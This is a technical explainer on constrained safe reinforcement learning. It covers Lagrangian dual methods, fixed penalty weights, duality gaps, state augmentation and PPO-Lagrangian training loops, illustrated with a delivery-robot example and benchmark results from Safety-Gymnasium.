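# Constrained safe reinforcement learning: Lagrangian dual methods and how they fail

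## The problem: earning reward under a limit on cumulative cost

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's control program, to do a task as well as it can while keeping some measure of harm under a set limit. The harm might be collisions, strained motors or an overloaded power line. Many researchers call the field safe reinforcement learning. Its most common technique penalizes harm and increases the penalty during training for as long as the harm exceeds the limit.

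### Reinforcement learning without a limit

At each step, an agent observes a state s (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed), picks an action a, and receives a number r, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that it picks action a in state s. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

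The return of an episode, one run of the task from start to finish, is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly under 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The environment and the policy are both random, so the same policy produces different returns in different episodes. Training aims to maximize the average return, J_R(π).

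Most methods in this field improve the policy by following a policy gradient. The agent runs its current policy for a while and records what happened. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return that follows from each state. The gap between what an action led to and what the critic predicted is the action's advantage, A(s,a), which is positive when things went better than the prediction. The policy network, or actor, with parameters θ, then takes a small step in the direction

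average of A(s,a) · ∇ log π_θ(a|s)

This step makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The agent then runs the new policy and the cycle repeats, often for tens of millions of steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice in experiments with cost limits, discourages large updates by giving no further gain for changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically a fifth. Bista's openly licensed textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops these ideas from first principles.

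### Adding the limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a second number to every step, the cost c. ("Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Costs add up over an episode in the same way as rewards, and J_C(π) is their expected total under the policy π. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and its own limit, and a feasible policy has to meet them all. Feasibility concerns the true expectation, which nobody observes directly: a policy whose cost averaged a little under d in twenty trial runs may still be infeasible.

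More reward is always better, but lowering cost is useful only until the agent is under its limit. Further reductions don't count as making it safer. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this distinguishes a constrained problem from an ordinary balancing of two goals. A policy whose cost is far below the limit has therefore often given up reward without any benefit.

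Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard account of the framework. Altman showed that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy applies the same rule at every step, although that rule may have to choose actions at random (recounted in Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2026).

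### A delivery robot

A small example shows why randomising can increase reward. On each trip, a parcel-delivery robot chooses between two routes. The short route, through a crowded square, earns a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 4. The long route, around the square, earns a reward of 6 and incurs no cost. The limit on expected cost is 1 per trip.

Let p be the probability that the robot takes the short route. Then

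J_R = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

J_C = 4p

The limit requires 4p ≤ 1, so p can be at most one quarter. Reward rises with p, so the best policy sets p to one quarter and earns 7.

Neither route alone does as well as randomizing between them. Always taking the short route earns 10, but its cost is four times the limit. Always taking the long route is feasible, but it earns only 6 and uses none of the cost allowance. An ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Here, with a single cost limit, randomizing earns one more unit of reward per trip than always taking the long route.

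The best policy still incurs a cost of 4 on one trip in four. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit is for, and "safe" has at least three meanings. In a CMDP, it means that expected cost, the average over many episodes, stays under the limit. The multiplier methods in common use are designed to meet this requirement. A stricter meaning is that cost stays under the limit in every episode, which *Saute RL* (2022) calls being safe "almost surely", that is, with probability one. The strictest is that the agent never enters an unsafe state, which a robot arm needs if exceeding its torque rating once can wreck the motor. Under the second meaning, the delivery robot would have to take the long route every time and settle for a reward of 6. The same is true under the third if the square counts as an unsafe state.

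### The benchmark robots

Much of the published evidence comes from simulated robots. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks and extends OpenAI's earlier Safety Gym. A task's name gives the robot, the job and a difficulty level, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal job at level 1. Point moves in a plane and can only turn and drive forwards or backwards. Car has two driven wheels, and Ant has four jointed legs.

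In Goal tasks the robot earns reward by reaching a series of target spots, in Button tasks by touching whichever button is lit, in Push tasks by moving a box to a target, and in Circle tasks by travelling along a circle. Depending on the task, it incurs cost by entering a marked hazard, knocking a fragile vase, running into a moving obstacle or crossing a boundary. In the velocity tasks, robots such as Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah earn more reward the faster they go, but they incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold.

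Published tables usually report cost as an undiscounted total per episode. Many of the reported figures run to several hundred, whereas a discounted total could not exceed 100 at γ = 0.99 with a cost of at most 1 per step. The usual limit is 25. Ji and colleagues use it for every constrained algorithm they test, and it also appears in the example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for their companion library, SafePO. On a velocity task, this limit allows an average of 25 steps per episode above the speed threshold.

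A cost limit of 25 is much stricter on some tasks than on others. PPO trained with no limit incurs a cost of 48.20 per episode on PointGoal1 and 943.57 on the Ant velocity task, so meeting the limit means cutting cost by about half on PointGoal1 and by more than 97 percent on Ant velocity. Ji and colleagues normalise some of their results so that a cost of 1.00 equals the limit and a reward of 1.00 equals what unconstrained PPO earns. On this scale, the PointGoal1 cost of 48.20 becomes 1.93.

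### Why a fixed penalty is a poor substitute

A much simpler way to discourage cost is to choose a weight w and train on r − w·c. The rest of the training code stays the same, which is a large part of why the method is popular.

The penalty fails on the delivery robot. With a weight of w on cost, the short route is worth 10 − 4w and the long route 6. If w is below 1, the robot takes the short route every time, at a cost of 4, and if w is above 1, it takes the long route every time and earns 6. At exactly 1, the two routes and every mixture of them tie, so nothing steers training towards the best policy, which takes the short route on one trip in four. The penalised problem also doesn't depend on the limit. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 means the best policy takes the short route half the time and earns 8, but the penalised problem is unchanged.

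The tipping point also depends on the task. If the reward for the short route rises from 10 to 14, the two routes tie at a weight of 2. At a weight of 1.5, the robot, which used to avoid the square, now crosses it on every trip.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a related result for a smooth problem: minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x under a limit between 0 and 1. Any weight on sin x below 1 gives the solution that ignores the limit, while any weight above 1 gives the opposite end, which meets the limit with the most room to spare but has the worst possible objective value. The right answer lies strictly between the two ends, and no weight makes it even tied for best.

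Larger problems are usually less abrupt, and an intermediate weight may give roughly the desired cost. But finding that weight takes trial and error, and each guess requires a full training run. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, a neural network had to drop at least half of its parameters, and a systematic search took seven complete runs to find a penalty that brought the network within a percentage point of the target. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the other six pushed it to 75 percent or more. An adjustable multiplier hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes taken from the same grid. The researchers concede that a finer search might well have found a working weight, and neither example involves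 reinforcement learning.

Spoor and colleagues supply the reinforcement learning evidence. For each of eight Safety Gymnasium tasks they trained PPO with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, repeating each with ten random seeds, and read off the weight at which average cost crosses the limit. That comes to 250 training runs per task, each of 35 million steps. For the four navigation tasks with the Point robot, the best weights were these:

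| Task | Cost of PPO with no limit (Ji and colleagues) | Best fixed weight at limit 25 (Spoor and colleagues) | Best fixed weight at limit 10 (Spoor and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 202.54 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Goal | 48.20 | 2.31 | 4.67 |
| Button | 151.38 | 4.33 | 7.95 |
| Push | 57.80 | 0.73 | 2.24 |

At a limit of 25, Button needs about six times the weight that Push does. Tightening the limit to 10 triples the weight for Push but raises Circle's by only a third. The unconstrained cost doesn't predict the weight either, since Circle has the highest cost of the four tasks and one of the lowest weights. Results varied a lot between seeds, so small gaps probably mean little, such as those among the four velocity tasks, whose weights all fall between 1.11 and 1.70. But noise is unlikely to explain a factor of six. Even a weight chosen by such a sweep can leave the cost far from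 the limit. On Circle, policies trained at the supposedly best weight for a limit of 25 ended with an average cost of 4.75.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that adapt to a new task from their recent experience without retraining, used a smaller sweep to find the largest penalty weight that preserved three quarters of the penalty-free return in each task. That weight was 1 in DarkRoom, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. The next weight tested above 1 was 3, so a weight of 3 reduced the DarkRoom agent's return by a quarter or more, while the Ant agent kept three quarters of its return at ten times that weight.

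Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalty weights make accountability harder. An outsider can test and dispute the claim "expected cost at most 25", and raising the limit to 40 visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight from 2 to 1.5 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated level to check the result against.

Penalties still suit problems where cost is a mild preference or where nobody can name a sensible threshold, since a weight then expresses the designer's intent and a hard limit would be arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints only when requirements are non-negotiable, and they acknowledge that constrained training has its own problems, including oscillation and extra settings to tune. For large neural networks, they prefer to start with a method that keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weight, now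 called the Lagrange multiplier λ, after each measurement of cost. The weight goes up if the cost was over the limit and down if it was under.

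## What the multiplier guarantees, and on what assumptions

Adjusting the weight after each measurement of cost amounts to searching for the right multiplier. Duality, a part of optimisation theory, shows that under mild conditions there is a multiplier at which the highest score any policy can reach equals the best reward of a feasible policy. A policy trained at that multiplier may still be infeasible, as in the delivery robot example.

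### The Lagrangian and the dual function

The Lagrangian puts the reward and the limit into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

A policy loses λ for every unit of expected cost above the limit and gains λ for every unit below it. At a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The dual function is the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given multiplier:

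D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

For every multiplier λ, D(λ) is an upper bound on the best feasible reward. A feasible policy has J_C ≤ d, so the multiplier term cannot bring L below that policy's reward, and D(λ) is the maximum of L over all policies. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound. For each policy, L is a straight line in λ. The maximum of straight lines is convex, so descent on D cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible reward.

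For the delivery robot, which takes the short route with probability p under a limit of 1,

L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(4p − 1) = 6 + λ + 4p(1 − λ)

If λ is below 1, the last term is largest at p = 1, which gives D(λ) = 10 − 3λ. If λ is above 1, it is largest at p = 0, which gives D(λ) = 6 + λ.

| Multiplier λ | Choice that maximises the Lagrangian | Expected cost (limit 1) | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | short route every time | 4 | 10 |
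| 0.5 | short route every time | 4 | 8.5 |
| 1 | any mixture | anything from 0 to 4 | 7 |
| 1.5 | long route every time | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | long route every time | 0 | 8 |

The lowest ceiling is 7, at λ = 1. The best feasible policy also earns 7, so the gap is zero.

The best multiplier is also what economists call a shadow price, the extra reward gained per unit increase in the limit. For any limit d between 0 and 4, the robot's best reward is 6 + d, so the best multiplier is 1. Above 4, the robot can take the short route every time, so raising the limit adds no reward and the best multiplier is 0. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. The best reward is a concave function of the limit, so each further unit of relaxation adds no more reward than the one before, and the multiplier is the function's slope. They use this to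 set limits that nobody could specify beforehand. The designer specifies a penalty for relaxing the limit, and the algorithm looks for the point where the marginal penalty equals the multiplier. If raising the robot's limit by u carried a penalty of u²/2, the limit would rise from 1 to 2.

### Why the gap is zero

The duality gap is normally zero in convex problems, where any weighted average of two feasible points is feasible and every local optimum is global. Policy optimisation is not convex, and Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) construct a small CMDP in which both properties fail in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*.

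Blending two settings that meet the cost limit can produce one that exceeds it, as a variation on the delivery robot shows. Suppose the robot reaches the square only by turning left at one junction, with probability p, and left again at the next, with probability q. It then crosses the square with probability pq, and keeping the expected cost within a limit of 1 requires pq ≤ 1/4. The settings (1, 1/4) and (1/4, 1) both meet the limit. At their midpoint, (5/8, 5/8), the robot crosses on 39 percent of trips, and the expected cost is 1.56.

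A change of variables removes the difficulty. Instead of listing the probability of each action in each state, one can describe a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. This is its occupancy measure:

ν(s,a) = (1 − γ) · sum over t of γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Expected return becomes a weighted sum of the entries,

J_R = (1/(1 − γ)) · sum over s,a of ν(s,a) r(s,a)

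and J_C has the same form with c in place of r, so both are linear in ν. The occupancy measures that policies can produce also obey linear equations, one per state, which balance the visits to a state against the episodes that start there and the discounted visits that flow in from other states. A problem with a linear objective and linear constraints is a linear program, and its duality gap is zero whenever a best feasible solution exists. Dividing ν(s,a) by the total for state s turns any solution back into a policy.

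In the two-junction example without discounting, averaging the two feasible occupancy measures gives a left turn at the first junction on 5/8 of all trips and at the second on 1/4 of all trips. The corresponding policy has p = 5/8 and q = 2/5. Under this policy, the robot crosses the square on exactly a quarter of its trips, which is within the limit.

For small problems, a solver can solve the linear program directly, as Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains in full. The post also cites a result from Altman's book that with n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, so a single limit needs a random choice in at most one state. But the linear program has a variable for every state-action pair, which rules it out for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

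In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) extended the result to continuous states and actions, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy is strictly within the limit. Their proof takes the best policies for two different limits and averages their occupancy measures. Some policy produces the averaged measure, and its reward and cost are the averages of the original two. The best reward at the midpoint of the two limits is therefore at least the average of the best rewards at those limits, which makes the best reward a concave function of the limit. Concavity makes the multiplier a slope of this function and, together with strict feasibility, makes the duality gap zero.

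### What the result depends on

Strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, requires some policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a positive margin ξ. For the delivery robot, the long route has a margin of 1. The condition also bounds the best multiplier λ\*. With a zero gap, D(λ\*) equals the best feasible reward, J\*. It is also at least the score of the strictly feasible policy π̄, which is J_R(π̄) + λ\*ξ or more. Rearranging gives

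λ\* ≤ (J\* − J_R(π̄)) / ξ

For the robot, the bound is (7 − 6)/1 = 1, which equals the best multiplier. Ding and colleagues use a looser version to cap the multiplier during training. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, their cap is 2/((1 − γ)ξ), or 200 when γ = 0.99 and the margin ξ is 1.

The smaller the margin, the larger the multiplier may have to be. If the delivery robot's limit were 0, no policy would have any margin. The dual function would be flat at 6 for every λ from 1 upwards, so the gap would still be zero, but the best multipliers would have no upper bound. If no policy can meet the limit, the dual function decreases without bound as λ grows, and the multiplier keeps growing throughout training. A later section covers this failure. Ding and colleagues consider Slater's condition mild because designers usually know of some very cautious policy. That is plausible for a robot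 that can stand still, but less plausible when several limits conflict. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro argue that nobody can check feasibility beforehand in problems such as dividing a budget among many users.

The theorem also assumes that training can choose from every possible policy, whereas a network with a fixed architecture represents only some of them. Let ε be the largest total error, in any state, when the network imitates the action probabilities of an arbitrary policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that the best dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

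(B_R + λ_ε B_C) · ε/(1 − γ)

where B_R and B_C bound the reward and cost per step, and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With both bounds and the multiplier at 1, an ε of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2, on a scale where the largest possible return is 100. They concede that the networks in common use may not have a small ε, since most output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

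One test of the theory used a grid where an agent can reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. When the Lagrangian was maximised exactly at each step, the duality gap vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per update, the gap shrank more slowly and should settle only near zero. Forcing the policy to treat neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and at the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn the task.

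Restricting the delivery robot to deterministic policies is more drastic, because it leaves only "always short" and "always long". The dual function doesn't change, since for any multiplier no mixture scores higher than the better of the two routes, so its minimum is still 7. But the best feasible policy is now the long route, with a reward of 6, so the gap is 1. Finding a good deterministic policy is also hard in general. Szepesvári's post gives a proof that even checking whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard.

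This gap can close in continuous problems. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the gap is zero for deterministic policies under non-atomicity, which means roughly that no single state has positive probability. A deterministic policy can then use the state itself as a source of randomness. For example, a delivery robot that sets off at random moments could take the short route only when it leaves in the first fifteen seconds of a minute, which would be about a quarter of the time.

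Three other departures from the textbook setting matter in practice:

- **An uncertain model.** If a policy has to meet its limit under the worst case in a range of possible transition probabilities, the gap can be positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap returns to zero once the range shrinks to a single value. Each policy may face a different worst case, so averaging two occupancy measures no longer averages their worst-case rewards and costs.
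- **Incomplete observations.** Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, treat the last l observations and actions as the state. They assume that the influence of older observations fades by a factor 1 − κ per step, which makes the error in expected reward or cost at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.5, it takes a window of 15 steps to bring this bound below 1. Training against a limit lowered by the size of the error keeps the policy feasible in the real problem, but Slater's margin has to be more than twice the error.
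- **A different starting point.** An ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state. A CMDP may not, because costs average over the starting states. In an example from Szepesvári's post, the best policy makes a harmful move with probability 2/3 when 60 percent of episodes start in the state where that move is possible. When every episode starts there, the only feasible policy never makes it.

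### Equal values do not give a feasible policy

The theorem guarantees that the best dual value equals the best feasible reward, but for the delivery robot the best multiplier doesn't determine a policy. At λ = 1 every mixture of routes scores the same, as it did under a fixed penalty of 1, so training could just as easily return p = 1 as the right policy, p = 1/4. Other multipliers also act like fixed penalties. Below 1 the robot always breaks the limit, and above 1 it never uses its allowance.

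Policies that solve the constrained problem often tie with policies that don't when the Lagrangian is maximised at λ\*. With the multiplier fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, so some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian. If every solution of the constrained problem must randomise, that deterministic policy is not a solution, even though it ties with one. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) state in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy is among the maximisers at λ\*, but a maximiser need not be optimal or even feasible.

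Szepesvári calls this mistake the "scalarization fallacy". Scalarisation means merging several objectives into one number. His post compares the mistake to one in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks all three moves at random, every strategy earns zero on average, including always playing rock. But an opponent who can adapt would exploit always playing rock, and only the evenly random strategy is safe. For the robot, p = 1 is a best response to a multiplier of 1, but its cost is over the limit, so the next update raises the multiplier. The update leaves the multiplier unchanged only at p = 1/4. In training, the policy and the multiplier can keep changing in response to each other, and the section on oscillation explains when this happens.

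If the maximiser at λ\* is unique, it must be the optimal policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, make the maximiser unique by adding a bonus for randomness, equal to the policy's entropy times a factor τ. The robot then takes the short route with odds of exp(4(1 − λ)/τ) to 1. At τ = 0.1, a multiplier of about 1.03 produces the one-in-four policy. The multiplier has to be accurate, because at λ = 1 the robot would take the short route on half its trips, at twice the permitted cost. In larger problems, the bonus also rewards randomness in states where it serves no purpose.

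Many convergence proofs avoid the problem of ties by establishing a weaker guarantee. Ding and colleagues show that, for policies stored as a table, the average shortfall in reward over T training updates is at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T), and the average excess cost shrinks at the same rate. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the shortfall drops to 1 only after 4.9 billion updates, although practical runs may do much better than this worst case. More importantly, the bound applies to the average over all the policies visited, not to the last iterate. To use it directly, an engineer would have to store every policy and draw one at random. Lu and colleagues object that this takes too much memory and that the cost limit holds only on average over the draw. For example, if each robot in a delivery fleet drew one policy and kept it, a quarter of the robots might cross the square on every trip.

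### Giving the policy the multiplier as an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a monitoring task that no fixed weighting of rewards solves. An agent moves between a base, R0, and two regions, R1 and R2. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If the agent chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place, which solves the task.

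Now the agent earns a reward of 1 at the base, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in the region with that weight and never leaves. The right policy maximises the reward only if both weights equal 1, and then so does every other policy, because they all earn the same.

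A fixed tour (R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, and so on) would also work and need no randomness, but the agent would have to remember its place in the tour, and an ordinary policy depends only on the current state. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the missing memory through state augmentation, which makes the multiplier part of the state. During training, the agent learns a policy π(a|s,λ) that maximises the Lagrangian for many values of λ at once. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra input. After training, the policy's parameters stay fixed, but the multiplier keeps changing, rising after a period of cost above the limit and falling after a period of cost below it.

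Suppose the delivery robot adds 0.1 × (cost − limit) to its multiplier after each trip, starting from 0.95. The robot takes the short route, and the cost of 4 raises the multiplier to 1.25. It then takes the long route three times, and the multiplier drops to 1.15, 1.05 and 0.95, after which the cycle repeats. One trip in four goes through the square, so the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 7. The changing multiplier produces these averages, which no fixed value would give.

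Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, every long-run average cost meets its limit. They also prove that the expected reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size and B bounds the gap between cost and limit. They assume Slater's condition, unbiased cost measurements, and that training has found a true maximiser for each multiplier. The last assumption is demanding for a neural network.

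The guarantee allows early violations of the cost limit. The procedure starts with a multiplier of 0, at which the delivery robot would take the short route on its first four trips and incur a cost of 16 when the limit allows 4. The multiplier then stays near 1, so the robot never offsets an excess of roughly ten units, though the effect on the average cost shrinks as trips accumulate. A smaller step size tightens the reward guarantee but increases this initial excess. Starting the multiplier near its long-run value would avoid most of the excess.

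In simulations of the three-place task, the agent switched abruptly between always staying in a region and always leaving, but its time in each region still averaged a third of the total. A standard primal-dual method switched in the same way but responded far more slowly. Its policy took about 8,000 more rollouts to change after the multiplier crossed the critical value, because it had to relearn its behaviour each time. A second experiment used four regions on a continuous plane, with minimum time shares of 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. All 100 test runs met all four requirements, but the task had no other objective to maximise, so the experiment tested feasibility and not whether the reward was near-optimal.

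State augmentation suits long-running systems whose costs can be measured during operation. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) applies it to radio networks, training one policy offline for many network layouts and multipliers so that only the multipliers need updating in operation. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026), up to 1,000 simulated electricity users share one limit on grid capacity. Each user keeps its own copy of the multiplier and repeatedly reconciles it with its neighbours' copies. Costs came within 0.2 percent of those under a central controller. Without the exchange, users stayed under the capacity limit only by postponing their demand indefinitely. The method requires that no user's actions affect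 another user's state, and it limits average load, so the grid must tolerate brief peaks above the limit.

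## Building the training loop: policy update, cost estimate, multiplier update

Much of the theory assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy for each multiplier λ, which would take a full training run for every value. Practical algorithms instead alternate between small updates to the policy and to the multiplier. The standard example is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a cost critic and a multiplier to PPO.

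### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

Each round has five steps. The settings quoted here come from the Safety-Gymnasium experiments that Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) report in *CSPO*.

1. The agent runs the current policy for 20,000 steps and records every state, action, reward and cost. The average total cost per episode is the measured cost.
2. Two critics train on these records. One predicts future reward, and the cost critic V_C predicts future cost.
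3. For each recorded action, the algorithm computes a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C. The cost advantage starts from the one-step error cₜ + γV_C(sₜ₊₁) − V_C(sₜ), which is positive if the step turned out costlier than the critic predicted. It then adds the errors from later steps, each weighted about 6 percent less than the one before.
4. PPO updates the policy with A_R − λA_C in place of the ordinary advantage.
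5. The multiplier becomes max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)), where η is its step size.

The last step is gradient descent on the dual function D(λ). Kushwaha and colleagues show that the slope of D at λ is d − J_C, where J_C is the cost of the policy that maximises the Lagrangian. For the delivery robot at λ = 0, the slope is 1 − 4 = −3, so gradient descent raises the multiplier. In training, the policy is only partly optimised for the current λ, so its measured cost gives only an approximate slope.

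Suppose the limit is 25, λ is 0.5, η is 0.02, and the latest batch of episodes had an average cost of 35. In one state, the robot drove straight over a hazard, an action to which the policy gave a probability of 0.30. The action had a reward advantage of 1.2 and a cost advantage of 2.0. The combined advantage is

1.2 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.2

This is positive, so PPO makes driving over the hazard more likely, even though the robot is already over its limit. With the usual clipping at a fifth, PPO sees no further gain once the probability reaches 0.36. The multiplier then rises to

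max(0, 0.5 + 0.02 × (35 − 25)) = 0.7

If the same advantages appeared in the next round, the combined advantage would be 1.2 − 0.7 × 2.0 = −0.2, and PPO would make the action less likely. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from going negative when cost is low. With λ at 0.3 and a measured cost of 5, the update would otherwise set λ to −0.1, which would reward the robot for incurring cost.

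The measured cost comes from the policy that collected the batch, so the multiplier is always updated one round late. The measured cost is also usually the undiscounted total per episode, whereas the critic predicts discounted cost.

### RCPO and the slower multiplier

RCPO, the algorithm introduced in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), trains the policy on discounted cost but adjusts the multiplier using fresh measurements of the quantity the designer wants to limit, such as a robot's average torque. The paper proves that, despite this mismatch, RCPO converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted cost is feasible under the original limit. A robot with a torque limit meets this condition if training can always reach a policy that applies no torque. The proof doesn't guarantee that the policy earns the best feasible reward.

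RCPO trains a single critic on r − λc, which requires one fewer network than PPO-Lagrangian, but the critic's target shifts whenever λ changes. PPO-Lagrangian trains two critics whose targets don't depend on λ, so a new multiplier takes effect immediately.

The proof also needs the multiplier to move on a slower timescale than the policy, an approach that Vivek Borkar applied to CMDPs in 2005. Let η₁(k) be the multiplier's step size at update k and η₂(k) the policy's. Tessler and colleagues require three things:

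- Each sequence of step sizes has an infinite sum, so training can travel any distance.
- The squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so sampling noise averages out.
- The ratio η₁(k)/η₂(k) tends to zero.

Steps of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy satisfy all three. By update 10,000, the policy's step is about 40 times the multiplier's. The policy therefore nearly finishes adapting to the current λ before λ changes much, so the measured cost is close to the true slope of the dual function. The critic has to learn even faster than the policy.

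Practical code rarely shrinks its step sizes this way. Instead, it updates λ once per round while the policy takes many gradient steps, which gives a similar separation. With 20,000 recorded steps, minibatches of 512 and ten passes over the data, the policy takes up to about 390 gradient steps for each change in λ.

Belouadah and colleagues prove that their own algorithm converges with a multiplier that moves faster than the policy, instead of slower, and is capped at λ_max. A fast enough multiplier would go to λ_max whenever the policy broke the limit and to zero whenever it was safely within it, so the policy would in effect train against a fixed penalty of λ_max per unit of excess cost. That can work, but λ no longer settles at a steady value, and the designer has to choose λ_max well.

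Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots with a limit of 25 percent on average torque. RCPO's final average torque ranged from 15.2 to 26.7 percent, slightly exceeding the limit on three robots. On HalfCheetah, it earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7 percent torque. Fixed weights of 0.1 and 100 kept torque near 14 percent but left the reward just below zero, while a weight of 0.00001 let torque reach 40.8 percent. But on Walker2d, the fixed weight of 0.1 beat RCPO on both reward and torque. The nonzero weights differed by factors of at least 1,000, so the experiment doesn't show that RCPO beats a carefully chosen fixed weight.

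### Starting value and step size

PPO-Lagrangian usually starts with a multiplier close to zero (0.001 in the experiments by Belouadah and colleagues) so that the agent can learn the task before the penalty becomes strong. They found that higher starting values often made PPO-Lagrangian overly cautious, while low ones could cause long violations or swings in cost. A low starting value is therefore reasonable in a simulator, where violations do no damage. On a real robot, a higher value is safer, ideally one near the multiplier's final value from an earlier run.

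The step size η determines how long the multiplier λ takes to reach a useful level. On PointGoal1, unconstrained PPO exceeds a cost limit of 25 by about 23, and the best fixed weight Spoor and colleagues found was 2.31. With η = 0.001, a multiplier starting from zero gains at most about 0.023 per round, so it needs at least 100 rounds, or two million environment steps, to reach 2.31. With η = 0.035, three rounds could be enough. But a large step also makes λ overshoot, and the section on oscillation covers the resulting problems and their fixes.

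Step sizes don't transfer between programs, because some optimisers, such as Adam, divide each step by the recent size of the gradient. If Adam updates the multiplier, λ moves by roughly η per round, however large the violation is. At η = 0.035, λ would then take about 66 rounds, instead of three, to reach 2.31.

### Keeping reward and cost in proportion

As λ grows, so does the gradient of A_R − λA_C, and the policy may change too much in one update. A common remedy is to divide by 1 + λ:

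(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. At λ = 1 they are equal, and at λ = 9 the cost has 90 percent of the weight. The division doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ.

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence that the policy's step size should shrink as the multiplier grows. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car with the multiplier held fixed. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, but worse at λ = 5. Their analysis gives a best learning rate proportional to 1/(L_R + λL_C), where L_R and L_C measure how sharply the reward and cost gradients can change. The analysis assumes strong convexity, which they acknowledge reinforcement learning problems generally lack.

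In practice, two adaptive rules set the learning rate, one to 0.001/(λ + 3) and the other to 0.015/(λ + 6)². The experiments scaled these rules and a constant learning rate by the same eight factors, from 0.2 to 4. The adaptive rules averaged returns of 529 and 531, with a standard deviation of about 15, while the constant rate averaged 514, with a standard deviation of 41. The adaptive rules are thus less sensitive to tuning, although the first exceeded the cost limit of 10, with an average cost of 10.99.

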